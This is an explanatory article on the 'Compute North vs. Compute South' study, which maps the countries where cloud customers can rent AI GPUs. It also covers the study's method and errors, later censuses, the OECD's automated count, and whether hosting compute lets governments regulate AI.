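# "Compute North vs. Compute South": mapping which countries host AI computing power

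## What the study counted and what it found

The terms "Compute North" and "Compute South" divide countries by the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) chips that customers can rent there. "Compute" is short for computing power. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins proposed the terms in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), an attempt to map the locations of the chips that companies use to build and run AI. Earlier researchers had looked mostly at who designs the chips (chiefly Nvidia, in the United States) and who manufactures them (chiefly TSMC, in Taiwan). Far fewer had studied where the finished chips end up, and the three researchers describe their map as the first attempt of its kind.

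A government might have several reasons to want to know where AI computing power is located. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a country may be open to espionage, sabotage, price rises or political pressure if its companies and public services run their AI on computers abroad. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a group of mostly rich countries, gives more everyday reasons in *The geography of AI compute*: AI services respond faster when the machines are nearby, and data centres can bring jobs and investment. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors were most interested in regulation. Lehdonvirta told TIME that if the machines are on a country's territory, "then you can enforce compliance".

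That idea is part of compute governance, which means regulating AI by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it runs on. Sastry and colleagues think regulators can control AI more effectively through chips than through data or algorithms, because they can detect a large cluster of chips, measure its computing power and block access to it, and because very few companies make the chips.

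### Chips, clouds and regions

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers originally designed for drawing images. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began using them to train neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI. Training builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it. The computing used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and a large model by then needed hundreds or thousands of GPUs working together in one data centre.

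Each time a trained model answers a request, it performs inference. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed for a training run, but popular services perform so many that inference already used most of the world's AI compute in early 2024. The division between Compute North and Compute South is based on the different demands that training and inference make on a chip. An older GPU may be too slow to train a large model in a reasonable time but still run a finished one well.

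The study covers the public cloud, meaning computing that a company rents out on demand to any customer. The authors compare this use of "public" to the one in "public house"; it doesn't mean state-owned. The study leaves out chips that governments own, mainly in supercomputers for scientists and the military, and the private clusters that companies such as Meta use for their own projects. The very large cloud companies are called hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly 70% of the world market for on-demand cloud infrastructure, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent control much of the rest, according to *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025), a later paper that draws on the same data.

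The authors chose the public cloud because university researchers and both small and large firms can use it, and because some leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had "compute partnerships" with the hyperscalers.

Cloud companies group linked data centres in one area into a region, usually named after a nearby city. Google Cloud defines a region as three or more "zones" in three or more physical data centres, though Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal currently have only one or two data centres. A customer who rents a machine has to pick the region where it will run. The choice can be narrow, because many regions have no GPUs and only a few have the best GPUs. The project page for the study, the Oxford Internet Institute's *The political geography of AI infrastructure*, gives the example of Amazon's P4d machines, which have GPUs for AI work. Customers could rent them in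 only seven places: Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Seoul, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Dublin. A researcher in Brazil who wanted to use one had to send the data abroad.

### How the authors took the census

The study used a simple method that others could repeat. The authors went through the websites of the six hyperscalers named above, and the menus customers see when they rent a machine, and listed all 187 cloud regions on offer in October 2023. They then mapped each region by looking up its city in a database of world cities. They counted Hong Kong separately from mainland China because it has a partly separate legal system and the cloud companies list it that way.

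They then recorded whether customers could rent each of five Nvidia GPUs in each region. The V100 (2017), A100 (2020) and H100 were successive flagships, and the H100 was the most powerful GPU for ordinary AI training at the time of the census. Nvidia introduced the other two, the A800 and H800, to get around US limits on chip exports to China, but the US later extended the limits to cover them. They classed a region as "GPU-enabled" if it offered at least one of the five GPUs, then added up the regions in each country.

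The study recorded whether a region had a given type of chip, but not how many, so a region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with twenty thousand. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call this a notable weakness, but they could do little about it because cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret. The researchers also had no data on memory or on the largest cluster a customer could assemble.

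The study's scope also excluded Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designs specifically for AI. They were left out "for logistical reasons", though the authors suspect that TPUs make up a significant fraction of all AI compute. The count also omits government supercomputers, smaller cloud companies and private clusters. Meta's private clusters alone were set to reach some 340,000 A100s and H100s, if its chief executive's announcement was right.

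To fill some of these gaps, the authors interviewed ten people between October 2023 and April 2024: five researchers, three people from the hyperscalers and two from policy. They wanted to check their approach and to hear why the chips might be where they are. None of the interviewees would or could say how many chips any region had. They generally agreed that American regions probably hold more GPUs of any given model than regions elsewhere, so the authors expect that a proper chip count would show wider gaps than their map does. That seems a fair guess, but it rests on the views of ten people whom the authors found through their own professional networks.

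Lehdonvirta and Wú work at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Lehdonvirta also has a post at Aalto University in Finland. Hawkins was at the Australian National University's Tech Policy Design Centre. The Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, a German entrepreneur's charitable foundation, funded their work. The foundation had already given the institute one of the largest gifts in its history, for new posts and research on AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Dieter Schwarz Foundation and Oxford announce major research collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2021). *Compute North vs. Compute South* passed peer review and came out on 16 October 2024 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which met in San Jose, California, the following week.

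### Where the chips were

The 187 regions were in just 39 countries (the study's term, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan), so most countries had none. In nine of the 39, no region offered any of the GPUs. The other 30 had a total of 101 GPU-enabled regions.

Even among the 30, GPU-enabled regions were very unevenly distributed. China had 27 and the United States had 22, while all the other countries combined had 52. Singapore came third with five, followed by Japan and South Korea with four each. The median country in the census had one. The share of regions offering GPUs was also higher in China (about three quarters) and the United States (about four fifths) than in the other 37 countries (roughly two fifths).

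China's lead disappears when only newer chips are counted. Customers could rent H100s in nine regions worldwide, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. A100s were available in 48 regions, including 18 in the United States and nine in China. The older V100 was the most widespread, with 81 regions, of which 19 were in China, 17 in the United States and 45 elsewhere. These figures add up to more than 101 because many regions offered more than one model. No region offered the A800 or H800, even in China. A few of the paper's regional subtotals don't match its rows, but the world totals do.

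Chinese cloud companies did not offer H100s in China, but there could still have been some in the country. TIME mentions reports of a black market in smuggled chips. One person interviewed for the study argued that such chips would go into private clusters, where they attract less notice, because a cloud company that openly broke the rules could lose its business with Nvidia.

All of this describes one month in 2023. A later census by Oxford researchers, including Lehdonvirta, covered nine cloud companies. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, spread across 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training. The two counts covered different sets of companies, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to growth.

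### North, South and Desert

"Compute North vs. Compute South" sorts countries into three groups by the best chip that customers could rent anywhere in the country. If at least one region offers an A100 or an H100, the country belongs to the Compute North, which has chips suited to training. If its only GPUs are V100s, it belongs to the Compute South, whose chips are better suited to inference. A country with no GPUs for rent from the six companies is in the Compute Desert.

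Four rows from the study's country table show the rule at work.

| Country | Cloud regions | GPU-enabled | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | North |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | South |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | South |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Desert |

The Netherlands would be in the Compute North even without its H100 region, because its A100s are enough to qualify. Brazil has more cloud regions than the Netherlands, but the number of regions doesn't affect the classification. Only one of Brazil's five regions has GPUs, and they are V100s, so Brazil is in the Compute South. Switzerland is also in the Compute South, despite being one of the richest countries in the world. According to the paper, it is the only Compute South country in the Global North, the loose name for the world's richer countries.

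Finland had a cloud region but no GPUs in it, so the study puts it in the Desert with countries that have no cloud region at all. Yet the Finnish town of Kajaani has LUMI, a supercomputer that a group of European governments set up, with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. "Compute North vs. Compute South" mentions LUMI as a possible serious alternative to the commercial cloud. The map left out LUMI's GPUs because they were in a government machine and because Nvidia didn't make them.

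The line between training chips and inference chips is also not sharp. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts 68 notable models trained on V100s and 85 trained on A100s. So the V100 can train models, but by 2023 it was a poor choice for training large ones. In the OECD's current version of the method, the V100 is in a middle tier, good for running models and for fine-tuning them (adjusting a finished model with some further training), while the A100 and H100 are still in the top tier. A different cut-off would move some countries from one group to another.

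With the authors' cut-off, the groups come out like this:

| Group | Members in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Compute North (17) | United States, China, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Compute South (13) | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
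| Compute Desert | All other countries |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues discuss the United States and China separately, as two superpowers competing over chips, and then turn to 15 other countries with training chips. Both superpowers also qualify for the Compute North, so it has 17 members. Of the 15, the authors count only India as outside the Global North. Lehdonvirta told TIME that the names are just an analogy, meant to draw attention to global divisions in AI compute. The analogy is loose for Taiwan, which dominates the manufacture of advanced chips but is in the Compute South because its only GPU-enabled region had V100s. All five Latin American countries with GPUs are also in the Compute South. South Africa is the only African country in either group.

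The Desert takes in 165 of the 193 members of the United Nations. Nine of them had cloud regions without GPUs: Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, the Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Several of these are very rich, so lack of money can hardly be the whole explanation. The others had no region from any of the six companies. They include Russia and Iran, which are under Western sanctions, and most of the world's poorer countries. Of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 13 had chips suited to training, four had only the older kind, and 21 had no AI chips for rent from the companies in the census.

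## How well counting cloud regions measures AI compute

The 2023 census needed to record only whether each cloud region offered each type of chip, so a few researchers with web browsers can carry out the method. Anyone can check an entry by opening the same menu the researchers used. The OECD lists reliability, transparency and low cost among the method's advantages over the alternatives. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an OECD working paper, describes the method for governments, so others can now repeat the count regularly.

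The count is also close to a direct observation of which chips ordinary customers, including most developers, could rent in a given country. According to TIME, the researchers think it is a good proxy for where the world's most advanced AI chips are. That claim is much harder to defend, because the count doesn't measure how many chips each region has.

### How much depends on a single region

The people Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that cloud regions differ greatly. One said that hyperscalers had given "the impression that they are almost omnipotent", which was "not quite the reality". Some regions have so few GPUs that only a handful of customers can use them at once, or that nobody could train a large model there in a reasonable time. A country with such a region still belongs to the Compute North if those few GPUs are A100s.

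Ten of the 15 Compute North members other than the United States and China each qualified through a single cloud region with A100s. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Israel, Italy, South Korea and Sweden. Applying other rules to the same country table shows how much their membership depends on that one region.

| Rule for entering the Compute North | Members in October 2023 |
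|---|---|
| At least one region with any tracked GPU, V100s included | 30 |
| At least one region with A100s or H100s (the study's rule) | 17 |
| At least two regions with A100s or H100s | 7 (United States, China, Ireland, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, United Kingdom) |
| At least one region with H100s | 2 (United States, Netherlands) |

None of these rules is obviously right. The loosest is reasonable, since developers had trained many models on V100s. The strictest excludes China, which would be a strange result for a map of AI power. Requiring two regions removes France, which "Compute North vs. Compute South" singles out for its AI developers, but keeps Ireland, whose A100s the paper attributes to the country's role as a base for the hyperscalers' infrastructure.

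So for more than half of the countries in the North, the classification depends on which rule is used. The Compute Desert category is less sensitive to the choice of rule, because a country with none of the five GPUs fails every rule in the table.

### Errors in the published figures

"Compute North vs. Compute South" includes its full country table, so readers can check the sums. Four statements in the paper don't match the country rows, and one of these mismatches matters.

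The table's row for the European Union lists 34 regions, 11 of them with GPUs, but the ten EU members in the table have 29 regions, nine of them with GPUs. Adding Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, which aren't in the EU, gives exactly 34 and 11, so the row probably includes them by mistake. The row overstates the EU's GPU-enabled regions by about a fifth, but correcting it doesn't change any country's group.

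The text also lists five GPU-enabled regions in Latin America, but the rows add up to six. Five is the number of countries (Mexico had two regions). The paper's point that none of these regions had anything better than a V100 is still true.

"Compute North vs. Compute South" states that only the United States had more regions with A100s than with V100s, but Israel, Italy and Sweden each had one region with A100s and none with V100s. The American margin was just one region, 18 to 17. The stronger evidence for an American lead in chip quality is that eight of the world's nine H100 regions were in the United States.

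The paper places all lower-middle-income and low-income countries in the Compute Desert. This is wrong for India, the world's most populous country, which the World Bank classed as lower-middle-income at the time. India had three GPU-enabled regions, one of them with A100s, and the paper puts it in the Compute North. The claim seems to hold for the other countries in those classes, although Indonesia, with two V100 regions, had moved up from the lower-middle class only in 2023. The paper also makes a smaller error in citing a 2024 classification by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for these income classes. Its reference list has no such document, and the IMF doesn't sort countries that way; it mainly divides them into advanced economies and emerging or developing ones.

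### AI chips that the census left out

Counting cloud regions can produce odd results. Italy is in the Compute North because of a single region with an unknown number of A100s, while Finland is in the Compute Desert despite the thousands of GPUs in the LUMI supercomputer. The authors reply that LUMI doesn't challenge the divide they drew because it is in the EU, but their map classifies countries individually, including Finland.

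Leaving LUMI out makes sense if the count is meant to show where a start-up can quickly rent computing power, since a government supercomputer is a poor substitute for a cloud region. But the study's argument is mainly about governments, and a government that wants AI chips within reach of its own inspectors doesn't need them to be commercially available. For that purpose, Finland looks misclassified.

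The census may also have missed AI chips in the other Desert countries with cloud regions, such as Belgium, Poland and Spain, because it tracked only five types. These did not include Nvidia's T4 or Amazon's Inferentia, which the OECD's later work classes as able to run AI models. A region with thousands of T4s and no other GPUs would have been recorded as having no GPUs. The paper's description of the Desert as having no public cloud AI compute "at all" is therefore too strong for the nine countries that had cloud regions. The census shows only that they had none of the five chips it tracked.

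The United Arab Emirates was one of the nine, with three cloud regions, but the label "compute desert" no longer seems to fit it. The consultancy Deloitte lists Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI cluster, among the major projects in the Middle East. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index by an American think tank, the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money that governments and companies have disclosed for national AI projects. Neither figure shows how many AI chips are running in the country today. Even once the chips are running, a new census by the same method could miss them, because a cluster reserved for a few large tenants might never be listed as a public cloud service.

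### The 2025 census

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the count in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), adding three European companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, to the original six. The nine have about 70% of the world market. Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur reported the results in *The New York Times* and dated the data to the end of 2024. The table combines the 2023 rows with figures from ITPro and, for the individual countries in the lower half, from the news site iAfrica.

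| | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| United States | 22 | 26 |
| China | 27 | 22 |
| European Union | 9 | 27 |
| Germany | 2 | 7 |
| Singapore | 5 | 6 |
| South Korea | 4 | 4 |
| Australia | 3 | 4 |
| South Africa | 1 | 4 |

Part of the 31% increase in the second row, over a little more than a year, comes from the longer list of companies. European firms run six of the 132 regions, which leaves 126 for the original six companies. The researchers also widened the list of chips, from only Nvidia models in 2023 to a list that includes accelerators from Chinese designers in the later census. A region that went from a hundred chips to fifty thousand between the two dates would add nothing to the total, because it was already counted.

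The figures for China show how misleading a growth rate would be. The number of Chinese regions with AI chips fell by five, but it is very unlikely that China had less AI compute at the end of 2024 than a year earlier. Cloud companies probably stopped offering old V100s, the chip most Chinese regions had relied on. The rise in the EU is more reliable. Even if all six European-run regions are in EU countries, the original six companies would still account for 21 regions, up from nine, though the wider list of chips may explain some of that increase.

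South Africa moved up a group because two of its four regions have chips suited to training, which would make it the first African member of the Compute North. It also tied with South Korea and Australia, but the tie reflects the unit of counting more than the three countries' computing power.

In South America, only Brazil still had AI chips for rent. Argentina, Chile and Peru dropped out. Each had been in the Compute South only because of one region with V100s, a chip that was seven years old by the end of 2024. A country in that position moves to the Desert if a cloud company retires the ageing chip in one city. The published accounts don't explain why the three countries dropped out, but this is the most plausible explanation. Argentina certainly still had some AI chips. Satariano and Mozur describe one of the country's most advanced AI computing hubs, a converted room at the National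 University of Córdoba full of ageing hardware. Despite these three losses, the number of countries with AI chips for rent rose from 30 to 33, so at least six others must have joined.

Reports of the census disagree about that last figure, though the argument doesn't depend on which is right. ITPro gives 33 countries, nine of them with only inference chips, while Satariano and Mozur give 32. Hong Kong probably accounts for the difference. ITPro's figures for the United States and China add up to 48 regions, but a chart in Durden's *Visualizing The World's AI Compute Hubs* (2025) gives the two countries 50, and Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which draws on the same Oxford data, treats "China/ Hong Kong" as one entry. Counting two Hong Kong regions under China would explain both gaps. Deloitte, quoting the Oxford researchers, gives 34. It may have used a different draft, since the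 researchers posted the paper on SSRN, where authors often revise their work.

The OECD reports that 101 of the 187 regions in 2023 were in its member countries. By coincidence, the number of GPU-enabled regions worldwide was also 101, so these two counts are also easy to confuse.

### The OECD's automated count

The OECD has since replaced browsing with software that queries each cloud company's public interface and lists every type of machine on offer, with the chips inside it. The software does this for each availability zone, the smallest location a customer can choose. A region contains one or more zones. The OECD then puts each chip into one of four tiers and gives each zone the tier of its best chip.

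| Tier | Suited to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; AMD MI300X; Amazon Trainium; recent Google TPUs |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia P100, P4 and M60 |

The OECD's method fixes several faults of the 2023 census. It includes AMD's chips and the custom chips of Google and Amazon, and it distinguishes regions with T4s from regions with no AI chips. The tiers are still rough. The top one includes both the A100, released in 2020, and the B300, which is several generations newer and far faster. The P100 is classed as having no AI capability, although Google researchers used eight of them in 2017 to train the original transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The tiers are therefore a judgement about what current models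 need, and the OECD will have to keep moving chips to lower tiers.

Counting zones also introduces a new distortion. If one company divides its data centres in a city into three zones and another treats the same number of buildings as a single zone, the first is credited with three times as many zones for identical hardware. The count also depends on which companies are included. The program covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, but Huawei and the American firms CoreWeave and Oracle are still to be added. Any country where Huawei is the only large cloud company would show no zones for now. For both reasons, zone counts are not comparable with the region counts of 2023 and 2025.

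The OECD still has no data on how many chips a zone contains. It hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity, and it warns governments against treating the current results as a definitive measure of success. This warning matters because the OECD plans to use the working paper's indicators in the OECD.AI Index, a composite measure of countries' AI capabilities. It published a technical paper for the index in February (OECD, 2026).

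### Comparing the count with measures of capacity

Lehdonvirta and his co-authors expected a proper chip count to show wider gaps than their map does. Epoch AI's list of large AI clusters allows a rough test. It gives each cluster's estimated total speed as the number of H100s that would match it.

| Measure (rounded shares of the world total) | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
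| Regions with tracked GPUs, October 2023 | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| Regions with AI chips, end of 2024 | 20% | 17% | 64% |
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |

"Compute North vs. Compute South" was right about the direction of the effect, which is large. The American share is almost four times as large by performance as by regions. China's share hardly changes from the second row to the third. Nearly all of the difference comes from the other countries, whose combined share falls from almost two-thirds of the regions to about a tenth of the computing power. According to Epoch AI, Germany, Japan and France, all in the Compute North, used to lead in supercomputing but now play only marginal roles in AI clusters.

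Some of this gap is due to scope. Epoch AI includes private and government clusters, and the largest private ones belong mostly to American technology companies. Its list also leaves out clusters that outsiders cannot find out about. Still, other evidence shows a similar gap. In the 2025 census, the EU has one more region with AI chips than the United States. Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. It also names Australia, Italy and South Korea as American allies with no major AI data centre publicly known to be operating, though each entered the Compute North in 2023 with a single A100 region.

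Broader measures of data centre capacity give less extreme results because they include computing unrelated to AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), most estimates put about half of the world's data centre capacity in the United States.

The count is more accurate for the countries with the least compute. Of the 101 GPU-enabled regions in 2023, 58% were in countries the World Bank then classed as high-income, 39% in upper-middle-income countries (mostly China), 3% in India, the only lower-middle-income country with any, and none in low-income countries. Most low-income countries are in Africa, and Satariano and Mozur cite a survey of the world's largest supercomputers in which one Harvard institute has more computing power than all African-owned facilities in Africa combined. "Compute Desert" therefore seems a fair description of the poorest countries, even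 if it fits Finland and the Emirates poorly.

Cloud companies are unlikely to publish how many chips they have voluntarily, but governments can demand the figures. Norway already requires data centre operators to register and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues expect other countries to introduce similar rules.

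## Whether hosting AI compute lets a government regulate AI

Lehdonvirta and his co-authors mapped where cloud customers can rent AI chips because they think a government can regulate AI more easily when the machines are on its own soil. Training or running a large model requires a data centre, which has a fixed location and is hard to hide. A state can send inspectors into data centres within its borders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction "the most enforceable form of jurisdiction", and small states have it as much as large ones. A law aimed at machines abroad is harder to enforce, and other states may contest it.

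"Compute North vs. Compute South" describes what each group of countries could do. A Compute North government could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training starts at a local cloud region. The paper suggests that such audits could shape which AI systems reach the world market. A Compute South government would have less influence over training but could decide which finished systems run on local machines. A government in the Compute Desert could do neither, because its citizens would be using AI trained and run under foreign law. A rich Desert country might build its own machines or put diplomatic pressure on a Compute North country, but poorer ones have few such options.

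The argument that hosting compute lets a government regulate AI matters most for states with no other means of doing so, such as Chile and South Africa. The United States has jurisdiction over many leading developers because they are American. The European Union has a market that developers don't want to lose, and its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based.

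### Whether developers can go elsewhere

Developers can move their work from a data centre in one country to one in another. Interviewees told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers could usually send training jobs to American regions without a significant loss of performance. "Compute North vs. Compute South" uses this to explain why the best chips stayed concentrated in the United States, but it also weakens the paper's case that hosting compute lets a government regulate AI. Suppose Sweden had required audits in its one A100 region in 2023. A developer who disliked the audit could have trained the model in Ireland or Virginia and then copied the model file to Sweden.

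Some work is harder to move. One interviewee described European organisations that wanted to train models at the level of GPT-4 on data that cannot leave Europe. Voice assistants work badly when the server is too far from the user. A host government has leverage over such work, so the Compute South's power over deployment may be more robust than the Compute North's power over training.

Even so, being far from the hardware is often only a nuisance. Satariano and Mozur describe Qhala, a Kenyan start-up that is building a language model for African languages on machines it rents outside Africa. Its employees cram their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data travels faster. A government that wants to keep out a foreign chatbot therefore has to block the service itself, which it can do whether or not it hosts any GPUs.

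Customers find it harder to avoid a country's rules by moving when few other countries host the chips they need. In 2023 nearly all the cloud regions with H100s were in the United States, so anyone who wanted to rent the best chips would have had difficulty avoiding an American audit rule. An EU-wide rule would also be harder to avoid than a Swedish one. But a country with one A100 region, as most of the Compute North had, could expect to lose customers if it imposed such a rule alone.

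A host government would also need a way to check what a training run is doing. Sastry and colleagues discuss several, including reports from cloud companies and monitoring that protects customers' privacy. They warn that such proposals vary widely in readiness and that some still need fundamental research.

Governments have taken a few steps toward regulating AI through computing power, but the measures in Norway and the United States sought information and didn't let either government decide which models developers may train. Norway's register of data centres doesn't make training depend on an audit. In October 2023 President Biden ordered officials to make companies report very large computing clusters and their locations. He also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked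 the order in January 2025.

Host governments have been more forceful about who runs the data centres. Many now insist on full operational control of cloud services, and some on majority local ownership, according to *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the American think tank CSIS. Britain, Germany and France have certification schemes that in practice keep some cloud companies out of certain public-sector work. These measures use territorial power, but they also suggest that having a data centre on its soil does not give a government enough control.

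### Laws that follow the company

A state can also claim nationality jurisdiction, which is authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they operate. The best-known example in cloud computing is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement use warrants to obtain data that American companies hold, even if the data centre is in another country. ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute* recounts that in June 2025 Microsoft France confirmed under oath at a French Senate hearing that it could not guarantee that it would keep data stored in France from the American authorities.

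China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors write only that the law may have effects outside China.

Both laws cover access to information. Neither lets a government order an audit of a training run in Frankfurt, and the US or Chinese government would probably need new rules to do that. The laws do establish that a home state can give its companies orders about machines abroad. Those companies must also obey the host country's law, so they can receive contradictory orders.

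American companies have responded with "sovereign" products for foreign governments. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It concludes that they increase local control but often change how a country depends on foreign companies without ending that dependence.

Choosing a local company doesn't completely solve the problem either, because a country that neither hosts the data nor is home to the company can still demand the data. ICLE's *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026), a brief from a law and economics centre that opposes strict sovereignty rules, cites *King v. OVH*. In that case, a Canadian production order demanded data that OVH, a European company, held in the EU.

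### How much compute American companies operate abroad

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far nationality jurisdiction could extend. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States. The projects, existing and planned, include supercomputers and clouds and are worth about $360 billion in total. The researchers recorded who would operate each project and used investment as a rough stand-in for computing power.

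| Operator | All projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, because they tend to run the expensive ones. The operators in the bottom row are unidentified, so the American share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if none of them is American, to 84%, if all of them are. Among investments with a known operator, the American share is about 75%.

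The sample has other weaknesses. The researchers first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", which probably turned up too many government-backed projects and too few ordinary commercial ones. Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources. The researchers add the figures for American and Chinese operators to reach a foreign share of about 53%, but the Chinese figure includes data centres inside China, so the total slightly overstates foreign control. Their list of American operators also includes Equinix, which mostly rents out space where customers install their own machines, so an order to Equinix may not give Washington much control over the customers' chips.

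Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate that the American government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start from an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of capacity is in the United States. They then add the American-operated share of the remainder:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

Using the 56% figure for AI investment gives a result of 80%. The calculation combines a market estimate of the capacity of very large data centres, whether or not they do AI work, with investment shares from an incomplete sample. The researchers call the result an initial estimate, and it is hard to rely on the exact number. It seems fairly safe to say that the American government could reach well beyond its own territory. The researchers also stress that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement, the company's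 cooperation and agreements between governments. They expect the American government would have to negotiate with the host countries.

Richardson and colleagues fault "Compute North vs. Compute South" for considering only territory. This is a fair description of the map, but the 2024 paper had already named the nationality of cloud companies as "one important issue that we did not consider". It gave the CLOUD Act as an example and called for research on the issue.

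### Three levels of compute sovereignty

In their 2025 census, Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford divide compute sovereignty, the degree to which a country controls the AI compute it depends on, into three levels: how much AI compute is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

On the second level, American companies ran 87 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. American or Chinese companies therefore ran at least 78 of the 84 such regions outside the United States and China. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions run by their own companies, according to ITPro. This is partly because the census covered only American, Chinese and European firms, so an Indian or South Korean cloud company could not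 appear in it. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local firms may add a meaningful amount of compute.

Even fewer countries are independent on the third level, because most of the chips come from Nvidia. Satariano and Mozur report that Chinese companies ran 19 AI regions outside China, and that 16 of these used Nvidia chips.

Malaysia, a member of the Compute South, shows how the three levels can point to different governments.

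| Level | Malaysia in October 2023 | Government with a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | One region with V100s | Malaysia |
| Cloud company | Chinese | China |
| Chip maker | Nvidia | United States |

Malaysia could inspect the data centre or set conditions for its operation. China could order the operator to cooperate with its intelligence services. The United States could block the operator from buying better chips, though export controls did not cover the V100. The map shows only that Malaysia has chips for inference. Since then, American companies including Amazon and Google have started building data centres in Malaysia alongside Chinese ones, and Tech Policy Press describes the country's strategy as hedging between the superpowers. Malaysia can turn to one group of operators if the other becomes a problem, although both are foreign.

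### Why countries host American or Chinese clouds

Malaysia's choice of operators raises the question of how much say host countries have over which companies operate there. In *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta and colleagues compare three explanations: cloud companies may follow trade, the superpowers may push their own companies into other countries, or host governments may favour companies from the superpower they trust more.

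The study uses the October 2023 data but counts availability zones instead of regions. Of the 526 zones that the six hyperscalers had worldwide, 316 were in 37 countries other than the United States and China. American companies owned 219 of these and Chinese companies 97. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for explaining an either-or outcome. If *p* is the probability that a zone in a given country is American, the model is:

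ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = b₀ + b₁(imports) + b₂(exports) + b₃(cooperation) + b₄(conflict)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the zone is American. The regression estimates each *b* on the right from the data.

| Factor | How the study measured it | Change in the odds that a zone is American |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | Imports from the US relative to imports from China | × 1.46 |
| Exports | Exports to the US relative to exports to China | No clear effect |
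| Cooperation | NATO member or designated US ally, against membership or observer status in the China-aligned Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | × 1.35 |
| Conflict | Military dispute with the US, against one with China, since 1990 | × 0.67 |

The last column gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise, a typical amount of variation between countries. Going from no dispute with the United States to a dispute is a change of about two standard deviations, so in this model a dispute cuts the odds of an American zone by more than half.

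Lehdonvirta and colleagues give most weight to evidence about conflict. Countries that had clashed with China have fewer Chinese data centres, whereas they might have more if the superpowers were using cloud companies to gain influence over their adversaries. Taiwan imports much more from China than from the United States, yet all its hyperscale cloud zones are American. The researchers conclude that trade and the host government's own choices explain the pattern better than pressure from the superpowers does.

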